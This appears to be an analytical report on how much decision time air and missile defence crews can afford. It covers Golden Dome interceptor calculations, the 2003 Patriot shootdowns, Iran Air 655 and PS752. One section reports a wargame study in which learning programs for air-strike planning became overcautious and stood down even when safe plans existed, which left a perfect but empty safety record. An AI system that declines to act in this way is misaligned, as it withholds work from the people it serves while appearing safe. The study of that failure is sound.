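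Hong's formula can also show the benefit of checking which attackers survived before firing again. Suppose the defender has 20 interceptors for 10 attackers and p is 0.8. Firing two at each attacker in a single salvo lets 0.4 attackers through on average. If there is time to look, the defender can fire one at each attacker first, and about two attackers will survive. Spreading the other ten interceptors over the survivors cuts the average to about 0.02. Firing just one more at each survivor leaves the average at 0.4 but uses about 12 interceptors instead of 20. A defender who waits too long to fire the first salvo has no time to look and gets neither benefit.

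### The choice of weapon

Waiting also reduces the number of batteries that can intercept the target. Once a target has passed a battery, the interceptor has to chase it from behind and may never catch up. Williams and Dahlgren simulated drones firing interceptors at North Korean long-range missiles 50 seconds after the missiles' launch. Interceptors from a drone off the west coast could reach few of the missiles, because most were flying away from it. From a better position to the north-east, interceptors averaging 3 kilometres per second could not stop either of the simulated missiles bound for Washington, D.C., but those averaging 4 kilometres per second could, about 155 seconds after the missile's launch.

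Networks can restore some of this choice. *Future Integrated Fire Control* (Young, 2005), an engineering paper from the defence company Northrop Grumman, describes units that share radar data so that the best-placed one can fire, sometimes before its own radar has found the target. The paper lists earlier launch decisions among the benefits. A crew could instead use the extra time to identify the target and still have time for a second shot.

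Young also argues that the force may not be able to wait for a launch decision from a distant central headquarters. Young proposes giving every unit the same data and the same algorithms, so that each arrives at the same recommendation on its own. But a wrong identification in the shared data would then produce the same wrong recommendation everywhere.

### Thirty seconds of decision time in space

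The clearest published figures on the effect of a decision delay concern intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) divides their flight into a boost phase of about three minutes, when the motors burn, a midcourse phase of 20 to 30 minutes in space, and a terminal phase of about 30 seconds. In midcourse, a missile can release decoys that fly just like the warhead. Hitting the missile during boost avoids that problem, but an interceptor has to be close by at launch. For launches deep inside a large country, interceptors have to be kept in orbit.

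In January 2025 a US executive order called for space-based interceptors as part of the system now known as Golden Dome. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, tests Brilliant Swarms, a proposal from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton that would use 1,000 to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kilograms each.

Wright's timeline for a solid-fuelled missile runs as follows:

- 30 seconds after launch: satellites can reliably detect the missile.
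- 45 seconds: the defence has tracked it for long enough to calculate where an interceptor should go.
- 75 seconds: the defence fires, if it has allowed itself 30 seconds to decide.
- 175 seconds: the last useful moment for a boost-phase intercept.
- 180 seconds: the motors burn out.

Firing at 45 seconds leaves no time for a decision at all, and gives the interceptor 130 seconds to reach the missile. Firing at 75 seconds leaves it 100. To cover distance d in time t with acceleration a, the interceptor has to change its speed by

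a × t × (1 − √(1 − 2d / (a × t²)))

Wright sets the acceleration a at 15 times that of gravity. The fuel needed grows much faster than the change in speed, because the interceptor has to carry and accelerate its own fuel. Wright therefore holds the number of satellites at 2,000 and calculates how heavy each would have to be to completely cover launches from 25 degrees latitude and above. In the "ascent" rows, the intercept can come up to 30 seconds after burnout.

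| Arrangement of the 2,000 satellites | Intercept | Mass if fired at 45 s | Mass if fired at 75 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of five | Boost | 19,900 kg | Impossible |
| Groups of five | Ascent | 2,620 kg | 10,900 kg |
| Evenly spaced, one at a time | Boost | 855 kg | 2,490 kg |
| Evenly spaced, one at a time | Ascent | 500 kg | 745 kg |

In the impossible case, the interceptor would have to travel 955 kilometres in 100 seconds, but it would cover only about 735 kilometres even if it accelerated the whole way.

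The same 30 seconds of decision time adds proportionally far less mass when more time is available. Against a liquid-fuelled missile that burns for five minutes, Wright's satellites in groups of five would weigh 780 kilograms with no decision time and 1,030 kilograms with 30 seconds, an increase of about a third. The same delay nearly triples the mass of the evenly spaced satellites facing a missile that burns for three minutes.

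If the satellites have to stay light, the defence needs more of them. Wright considers a 240-kilogram satellite, three times the weight of the heaviest in the proposal. Fired at 45 seconds, it could defend a circle about 150 kilometres in radius, and closing the gaps between the circles would take about 14,000 satellites. Fired at 75 seconds, it could defend a circle only 100 kilometres in radius. Wright doesn't give a total for that case, but each circle would have less than half the area, so simple scaling suggests over 30,000. The 14,000 satellites could engage only one missile at a time from the same place over most of their coverage.

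*The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract from an American Physical Society meeting, gives 4,000 as the number of interceptors needed to defend the continental United States against one solid-fuelled ICBM, with 30 seconds to assess the situation, and 40,000 for a salvo of ten. These numbers aren't comparable with Wright's 14,000, which is for a particular light satellite fired with no decision time. But in both analyses, allowing more time to decide requires a larger system, and an attacker can multiply the size required by launching several missiles together.

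Despite these disadvantages, Wright thinks that firing at 45 seconds would be a mistake. The missile travels less than 10 kilometres between detection and that moment, so the defence would know little about its type or where it is going. Few interceptors are in range of any one launch site at a given time, and the defence could waste one on a missile that poses no serious threat. The interceptor would also need more fuel to correct its course, because the predicted meeting point would still be very uncertain. By 75 seconds the missile has gone about 70 kilometres and its first stage has burned out, which confirms whether it uses solid or liquid fuel and helps the defence predict its path.

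Booz Allen's presenters appeared to argue that AI tracking would make very early firing possible. Wright replies that firing so early probably wouldn't be an effective strategy even if it were possible. An interceptor fired too soon is more likely to miss or be wasted, which gives the defence a reason to wait apart from sparing innocent people.

### How earlier studies treated the delay

The US National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) also compared decision times of zero and 30 seconds. It assumed that satellites would detect a solid-fuelled missile after 30 seconds and a liquid-fuelled one after 45, and that the defence would need another 15 seconds before it could commit an interceptor without a high risk of wasting it. According to Williams and Dahlgren, allowing 30 seconds for a decision raised the number of orbiting interceptors needed to cover Iran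 and North Korea from 450 to 700 against liquid-fuelled missiles, and from 1,100 to 2,200 against solid-fuelled ones.

Williams and Dahlgren measured delay differently in their own simulations. They used a total time from the missile's launch to the interceptor's launch, and tried 30, 50 and 75 seconds. Set against the National Research Council's timeline, those totals leave very little room for deciding:

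| Total delay (CSIS) | Left for a decision, solid fuel | Left for a decision, liquid fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | None (15 s short of a usable track) | None (30 s short) |
| 50 s | 5 s | None (10 s short) |
| 75 s | 30 s | 15 s |

The CSIS maps show that shorter delays enlarge both the area that drone-launched interceptors can defend and the area where they get two shots. Williams and Dahlgren suggest shortening the delay with better sensors. Airborne radar, for example, might detect a launch 10 to 15 seconds sooner than satellites do. If a sensor saves 15 seconds, the defence can either fire 15 seconds earlier or take 15 seconds longer to decide, but the maps show only the benefit of firing earlier.

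The two reports also differ from Wright on when it becomes too late to intercept a missile. Williams and Dahlgren count an intercept as useful up to 100 seconds after burnout. Wright allows 30 seconds at most, arguing that missiles can release their warheads and decoys within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout. The National Research Council set an even earlier deadline for some targets, because a solid-fuelled missile from North Korea can reach parts of Alaska even if its motors stop 30 seconds early. For a missile that burns for three minutes, the last useful intercept falls between 150 and 280 seconds after launch, depending on the assumption. Much of the disagreement over whether a defence has 30 seconds to decide comes from these different deadlines.

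Even with no decision time, the National Research Council thought boost-phase defence impractical for almost all missions, mostly because interceptors could not get close enough. Removing the decision would therefore not have rescued it. It would also have moved the human judgement to before the attack. The Council wrote that the commander on the spot would need authority in advance to fire as soon as a launch was detected, and the plan for one cancelled interceptor had its crews operating under "weapons free" in expected periods of combat. (Some policies treat fast threats as an exception for the same reason.)

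### Learning never to commit

A system that is free to wait may never act. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained seven learning programs to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator. Because the task is attack, the results don't directly address when to fire an interceptor, but they show how a program can learn to hold back too much.

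For each mission, each of the seven programs either chose a complete plan or stood down. Six of them were trained to keep violations to 5%. A violation meant losing too many crewed aircraft (in practice, even one), returning with too little fuel or entering closed airspace. Standing down never caused a violation and still scored about 0.34, while a successful strike scored about 0.7.

Bagci and colleagues then measured how often the strike aircraft deferred, meaning that it failed to commit to the attack, when each program flew its preferred plan. The program that was not held to any limits never deferred, but it violated a limit in 44% of its test missions. Five of the other six deferred in 20% to 55% of missions. The sixth deferred in 95%, but it had hardly learned anything, and Bagci and colleagues caution against treating its result as typical of its method.

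Some of this caution was unnecessary. In two of the five scenarios, there was a plan that destroyed its targets and caused no violations in 200 test missions. Each of the five restricted programs that had learned something was trained three times, and in those two scenarios they did not commit in 23 of the 30 results. In the other three scenarios, the same programs committed in 42 of 45.

A program needs at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a plan causes violations no more than 5% of the time (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). A program that is penalised or blocked each time something goes wrong may never collect that many. In the version that Bagci and colleagues designed, one violation stopped risky experiments in the same scenario for about 20 missions.

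In one scenario, two of the program's three training runs committed the aircraft only 58 and 64 times in 1,200 exploratory missions, and 55 and 54 of those attempts, respectively, caused violations. Both runs ended up standing down. The third run, under the same rules, happened to find the safe plan and kept using it. Bagci and colleagues suspect that something similar held back the other programs, but they haven't shown it.

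A program that always stands down has a perfect safety record, whether no safe plan exists or the program failed to find one. Similarly, if developers judged an air-defence fire-control program only by its mistaken engagements, it could score perfectly by never firing. They would detect its failure only if they also tested it against real attackers and counted how many got through.

### What the models assume about the target

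Nearly all of these calculations assume that the target should be shot down. Hong's formula counts missed threats and treats every object as a threat. The CSIS maps show where an interceptor could reach a missile in time. Wright comes closest to the problem of identification by explaining why an interceptor fired at 45 seconds might be wasted, but the calculations don't include the probability of that mistake. They include the extra mass required for thirty seconds of decision time, but no benefit from the delay.

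*Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions* (Berman, 2006), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, does include identification. In its model, the operator of an armed aircraft takes time to classify each target and then decides whether to fire. The operator may classify a target wrongly and can be affected by stress. But the targets are on the ground, and the model measures success by the shares of valuable targets destroyed, munitions used and engagements carried out, and by the time taken. A wrong shot therefore counts against the mission only because it wastes time and munitions.

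The airfield example shows what the missing figure would have to be. With the 0.8 probability and the losses used earlier (100 for a leak, 200 for a mistaken engagement), waiting from 147 seconds to 185 adds 12.8 to the average loss, because the crew gives up its second shot. To make up for that, the extra 38 seconds would have to reduce the chance of a mistaken engagement by at least 6.4 percentage points, from 20% to 13.6% or lower. Waiting from 100 seconds to 147 costs only the third shot, and a reduction of 1.3 points would be enough. From 42 seconds to 100 it would take about a quarter of a point. (The real thresholds are somewhat higher, because further checks will sometimes clear an attacker by mistake.)

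On these numbers, a crew with several shots available should accept the early part of the delay for almost any improvement in identification, but should accept the last part only with good evidence that it will help. The models don't measure how much identification improves during the delay, which depends on the crew's sensors, radios and judgement.

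## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. After the loss of the Tornado, some units tried something close to the proposal, letting the system track and classify objects on its own but holding back the launch to allow a second look. This is the closest thing to a combat test of delaying the fire decision, although nobody designed it as an experiment and the US Army's full investigation reports are classified.

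The batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, or over 4,500 for each missile. If the system had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its missile alarms would have been false.

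### The British Tornado

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March (early on 23 March local time). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's own inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. The Tornado began its descent, and its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
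2. A symbol on the battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew.
3. The battery sent the track an IFF query and got no reply.
4. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

The RAF board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known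 to have.

Published accounts give different figures for how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The Cove, an Australian Army website, also gives one minute, but says that three minutes passed between the system classifying the Tornado and the missile destroying it. The two figures are compatible because the three minutes also include the missile's flight and any steps before or after the decision. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allow a Patriot crew 10 to 60 seconds to identify a track and another 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile.

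John Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives a third figure, "less than 10 seconds". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, uses it in a passage about ballistic missiles and doesn't explain it. It may be the time the crew took to decide rather than the time they had. The one-minute figure is better supported, because the RAF board had witness statements from both countries and shared information with the US Army's investigators.

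In the board's most important finding for the proposal, the Ministry of Defence says the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had held its fire. The change of path would have provided new evidence, which another query to the broken IFF would not have done. But the crew's Patriot training had taught soldiers to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

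However, the Ministry of Defence doesn't say how long the crew would have had to wait. Waiting until the latest firing time would have spared the Tornado only if its path had changed enough within the minute. Otherwise the crew would still have fired, because a real anti-radiation missile would by then have been about to hit their radar.

US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The investigation found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined.

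### Launchers on standby

Commanders now had good reason to distrust the automatic mode, but they still needed it because a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complicated for a crew to work through by hand. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley writes that units compromised by staying in automatic mode but switching their launchers to standby. The computer could still track and classify objects, but it could not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders "apparently wanted a 'second look'" before the system fired.

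With the launchers on standby, the system would not fire if the crew did nothing, even in automatic mode. The units kept most of the speed of automatic preparation and regained the safer default of semi-automatic mode. The proposal recommends this separation between preparing and firing, but the units had improvised it from a control meant for something else. Putting a launcher on standby makes it unavailable without prompting anyone to check whether a particular track is really a missile.

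Hawley's two accounts date the practice differently. In *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an article for Armed Forces Journal, he says it became standard in some units after the shootdowns (plural). In 2017 he says units adopted it after the Tornado shootdown and that it was in force when the F/A-18 was shot down. The 2017 account fits the other evidence better, since two separate accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown mention an order to bring launchers up. Some units may have begun the practice after the Tornado and others after the F/A-18.

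Standby stopped launches, but a battery's radar could still alarm pilots. Preparation that a crew can reverse may therefore still provoke someone else into an irreversible act. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a US F-16 pilot who believed that a Patriot radar had targeted his aircraft fired a missile at the battery, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes an F-16 pilot who complained that Patriot crews "were locking us up on a regular basis".

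### The US Navy F/A-18

Patriot crews had been seeing missiles that didn't exist since before the invasion. Riggs (2004) reported this in *Blue On Blue* for the Texas television station CBS 11, after spending time with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. In one incident, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the CBS team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already had trouble with false tracks, but the Army did not tell units in Kuwait about it.

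On 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. Central Command's summary of its investigation, Hawley's account and Riggs's unnamed Army sources together give the following sequence:

1. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile too, and concluded that it was the target.
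3. The tactical director, an officer at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. The battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired two interceptors.
5. The interceptors destroyed one of the F/A-18s and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to Hawley, the tactical director only wanted to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or did not remember it under pressure. His order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode:

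| Launcher | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| On standby | No launch | No launch |
| Brought to ready, with a track classified as a missile | No launch until the crew authorises it | The system fires unless someone stops it |

A Patriot launches once every launch condition is met, so the last condition to be met is in effect the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, that is normally the crew's authorisation. On 2 April the system needed no authorisation and had already misidentified a track as a missile, so only a ready launcher was missing. By using standby to prevent a launch, the units had made the order to get ready in effect an order to fire, though it still sounded like preparation.

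News reports of Central Command's summary differ on this order. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But the summary, as quoted in the news story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, says the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles were launched. This wording supports Hawley's version but doesn't show what the officer intended. The summary adds that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, without saying how.

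Riggs's sources say that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. The crew had little time because the battery was supposedly about to be hit. Even so, an order that only readied the launchers would have left some of that time for the check.

The sources also disagree about what the crew was looking at. Central Command says that operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false track, and that the interceptor's own seeker, finding no missile there, locked onto a nearby aircraft. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* suggests that two similar radars following the same aircraft can produce a "ghost" missile. If so, the speed check might not have exposed the error, because a ghost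 could appear to move like a missile.

This kind of ghost would also explain why agreement between the batteries was misleading. According to the Central Command summary, the matching reports made operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But if the same interference caused both reports, the second provided little further evidence of a missile.

Riggs also describes a battery that waited. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery saw the track of White's wingman, in the other F/A-18, change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch but held fire while they examined the flight data, and the wingman returned safely. Alpha's crew used the extra time to correct the kind of mistake that had just killed a pilot. They had that time because they were farther back, so the case doesn't show that the battery near Karbala could have done the same.

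The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. If so, holding fire was right, but a crew that no longer trusts its screen will also hold fire against a real missile. None of the battalion's data recorders were working, so these comparisons depend largely on people's memories.

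### The dispute over aborting the shot

Patriot crews can abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley reports that an Army board of inquiry into the 2 April shootdown found enough evidence available at the time to have ended the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley calls this "an obvious example of hindsight bias", the tendency, once the outcome is known, to see the clues as clearer than they were. He thinks the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

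The published timing favours Hawley. White's father said Navy officials had told him that White saw the two launches and tried to evade the missiles, but that they destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds. In that time, someone would have had to doubt the track, check it, conclude that it was an aircraft and order the abort. The officers may well have been able to call up the speed data by pressing a button, but two batteries were reporting the same missile and the officers had no obvious reason to check. Hawley doubts that the launch crew even knew it had engaged an F/A-18.

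The board's evidence is classified, so outsiders can't check whether there was a clearer warning. Central Command doesn't seem to have acted on the recommendation. Its spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted".

### What the Army Research Laboratory found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted an explanation of how the air-defence branch had got into a position where the two engagements were almost inevitable, rather than another reconstruction of them. Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people who knew the system, and watching crews train and operate.

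*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) calls the study a root cause analysis. This case study covered two accidents, so it can give a plausible chain of causes but can't measure how much each cause contributed. Hawley was not a neutral observer, because he had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992.

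The team counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine of ballistic missiles and two of friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistaken. With only 11 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 52%. The figure is also a share of engagements, not the chance that a passing aircraft would be shot at. The Defense Science Board points out that Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown.

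Hawley's team named two main causes. The first was "undisciplined automation", in which the designers automated whatever they could and left people to catch the system's mistakes, without establishing whether people could do so. The second was automation bias, in which crews accepted the system's recommendations without checking them enough. The team was careful not to blame the crews too much. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem and the Army had not taught crews about it. The Army's training emphasised rote drills, and its personnel system put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

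One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost any incoming object that Safeguard detected would have been a warhead, and failing to fire would have been catastrophic. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many friendly aircraft. Hawley's main criticism is that its automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which a crew can influence an engagement. The standby practice was an attempt to add such a point.

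The Defense Science Board independently reached a similar conclusion. It judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, but described its operation as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software. The Board wrote that this design would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It called for a protocol that "allows more operator oversight and control of major system actions", along with reliable IFF and better sharing of the air picture.

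### Giving the decision to the Air Force

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, began requiring batteries to get specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Trench Art adds that commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode.

The new rule separated preparation from firing by making a battery get permission from someone far away. Someone with a wider view of the sky might well have recognised the Tornado or the F/A-18. But a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask for permission and get an answer, according to Hawley. When permission can't arrive before the latest firing time, the rule has the same effect as an order never to fire. In Hawley's view, it "took Patriot out of the fight".

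The rest of the campaign did not show how many enemy missiles the rule would have let through. Patriot units fired no more missiles, and by luck, as Hawley puts it, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The absence of further mistaken shootdowns is therefore weak evidence that the rule was good. Hawley wrote in January 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine of the same year says that missile batteries typically hold that authority for ballistic missiles, so practice may have varied between commands.

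### A separate act of consent

The Army later replaced the standby practice with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Hawley says it has the same operational effect as putting launchers on standby "but without the downside".

This corrects the fault that the F/A-18 shootdown exposed. A crew can bring its launchers to ready to save time without also giving permission to fire. Consent also applies to a particular track, whereas a launcher's status applies to anything it might shoot at. Saying "ready" about one suspected missile should not authorise the system to fire at every other track that meets its criteria.

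The gate has to be a distinct act, and its effect must be the same in every mode. On 2 April the officer who gave the order was at the command centre, while the setting that determined its effect was at the battery. Training might have helped him remember the setting, but a better design would not require him to, because only "engage" would ever fire a missile, not "ready". The same reasoning applies to radio orders, software menus and any later upgrade that adds another automatic mode.

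A time limit would weaken such a gate. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it does so unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Weapon Safe corresponds to level 5. Patriot on 2 April was closer to level 6, but the veto period began when the launchers became ready, and nobody at the command centre seems to have realised it.

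Even a well-designed gate depends on the person who operates it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and chose to fire. The officers who mistook White's aircraft for a missile were so confident that they might have consented too, though they would at least have had a chance to check its speed first. Hawley and colleagues define "positive human control" as a firing decision that comes from conscious problem-solving rather than from simply accepting the system's recommendation. A consent button can't guarantee this, because an operator can press it without thinking about the track.

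The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported better communications and software that classified objects more accurately. Crews began to learn to question the system's classifications. But when the Army tested a major software upgrade in 2006, Hawley found that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He blamed much of this on training, which had again focused on completing scheduled events instead of making sure crews could judge what was on their screens.

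## Other mistaken shootdowns from 1988 to 2026

The captain of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes had to turn a key before his ship could fire its missiles at an aircraft. On 3 July 1988 an Iranian airliner reached the range at which he had said he would shoot. He waited about another minute and a half, then shot it down. Neither the need for his explicit consent nor the delay saved the aircraft. The questions asked about the Patriot cases of 2003 also apply to this shootdown and the later ones: how long the crew had, what could have corrected the mistake, whether the crew could have waited longer, and whether waiting would have helped.

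### Iran Air flight 655

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The flight was 27 minutes late. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and from witnesses. Counting from take-off, with distances in nautical miles, the main events were these:

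1. **0 minutes, 47 miles:** the ship's radar detected the aircraft.
2. **3 minutes, 34 miles:** an operator reported a military transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and the crew labelled the track an F-14.
3. **4 minutes, 28 miles:** the ship told its headquarters that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Headquarters agreed but told it to warn the aircraft first.
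4. **5 minutes, 20 miles:** Captain Rogers decided not to fire yet. The crew pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft.
5. **Nearly 7 minutes, 15 to 12 miles:** the crew began to report that the aircraft was descending.
6. **7 minutes, 10 miles:** the ship launched two missiles, which hit the airliner 8 miles away. About 290 people were on board.

Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His air-warfare officer had wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers held off because the ship had picked up no radar signals to support the identification. The airliner flew ten miles between the planned and actual firing points, which took about 95 seconds at its speed of roughly 380 knots. Fogarty praised the delay, writing that it showed "an appreciation for the seriousness of the consequences".

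Rogers could hardly have waited longer. Iran had Maverick missiles that an aircraft could launch from up to 13 miles away, so when the aircraft was 10 miles away, he had already let a possible attacker get close enough to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Rogers would also soon have been unable to use his own missiles.

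During the wait, the ship's computer held good evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, but Rogers was getting a different account from his crew:

| | What the crew told the captain | What the ship's computer recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A military code used by Iranian F-14s | Only the code that the control tower had assigned to the flight |
| Height | Descending over the last few miles | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet |
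| Speed | Increasing | 371 to 385 knots over the last 16 miles |
| Path | Off the airline route and moving into an attack position | 3.4 miles from the centreline of a 20-mile-wide airway |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas, but the part of the equipment that listened for replies did not follow the track automatically. For almost 90 seconds it kept listening to the area around the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. When another member of the crew queried the airliner again, he got only the civilian type of code. This second check gave a different answer from the first, as a useful check should be able to, yet the F-14 label stayed. (Military aircraft can transmit that type of code too, so the answer didn't rule out a fighter.)

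Investigators never fully explained the reports that the aircraft was descending. The operator may have misread his display, or listeners may have mistaken its decreasing range for decreasing altitude. A Navy medical team suspected that stress and expectation had distorted what the operator saw. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, pointed out that the air-warfare officer could have checked the report by glancing at his console.

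Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it would have settled the decision either way. If Rogers had fired at 20 miles, he would have had the wrong identification but the correct altitude. Because he waited, he also heard the false report of a descent, which gave him another reason to fire.

During the wait, he focused mostly on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate threat, rather than on the track. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to keep the other pointed at the boats that books and equipment fell from the desks. The large screens in front of him couldn't display an aircraft's height. He therefore had much less time to identify the aircraft than the 95-second delay suggests.

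The tests the crew did carry out were poor ways to distinguish an airliner from an attacker. The crew broadcast five warnings on the military emergency frequency and four on the civil one, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be listening to the civil one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. If, to use invented figures, 95% of attackers and 80% of busy airline crews would not answer, silence would raise the probability that the aircraft was an attacker from 50% to only 54%. Repeating the call would add almost nothing if the pilot was still on another frequency.

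Pointing the fire-control radar at the aircraft had the same weakness. A fighter pilot might have noticed and turned away, but an airliner's crew would normally have had no warning. One member of the Vincennes crew thought that the aircraft responded by veering towards USS Montgomery, another American ship. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect an attack until proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". By that standard, waiting could save the airliner only if its pilot did something that an attacker would not.

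Better evidence was available on the frigate Sides, 18 miles away. Its crew was watching the same aircraft, and roughly a minute before the launch its captain judged that it was no threat. He based this on the distance at which it would pass his ship, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the absence of military radar signals and previous experience. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular flight that sailors associated with pilgrims to Mecca, and one said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who didn't remember hearing it. The Sides was under Rogers's tactical command. On the Vincennes, an officer jumped up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

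Waiting clearly did not correct the error in this case. The time may still have been long enough to be useful, since reading a height from a screen takes a few seconds. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. For the delay to help, someone needed to have the job of checking the evidence for the F-14 label and asking the crew of the Sides what they saw.

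### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

In January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner about five minutes after it took off from the city's international airport, killing all 176 people on board. The crew was using a radar that was pointing the wrong way, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, whose reports were wrong even though their radar was right.

*Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), from the aviation news service AIN, and the German broadcaster DW both summarise the factual report that Iran's Civil Aviation Organization published that July. The crew had recently moved their Tor-M1, a mobile short-range missile system, without realigning it with north, so the directions it showed were off by 107 degrees (later accounts give 105). An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like an aircraft or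 missile heading for Tehran.

According to the defence publisher Janes, the crew tried to report the target to the Air Defence Coordination Centre within 30 seconds of detecting it, but recordings indicate that the centre never received the message. The centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier, so it might have recognised the aircraft and noticed the alignment error. When no answer came, the operator judged the target to be a threat and fired the first of two missiles without the approval that Iran's procedures required.

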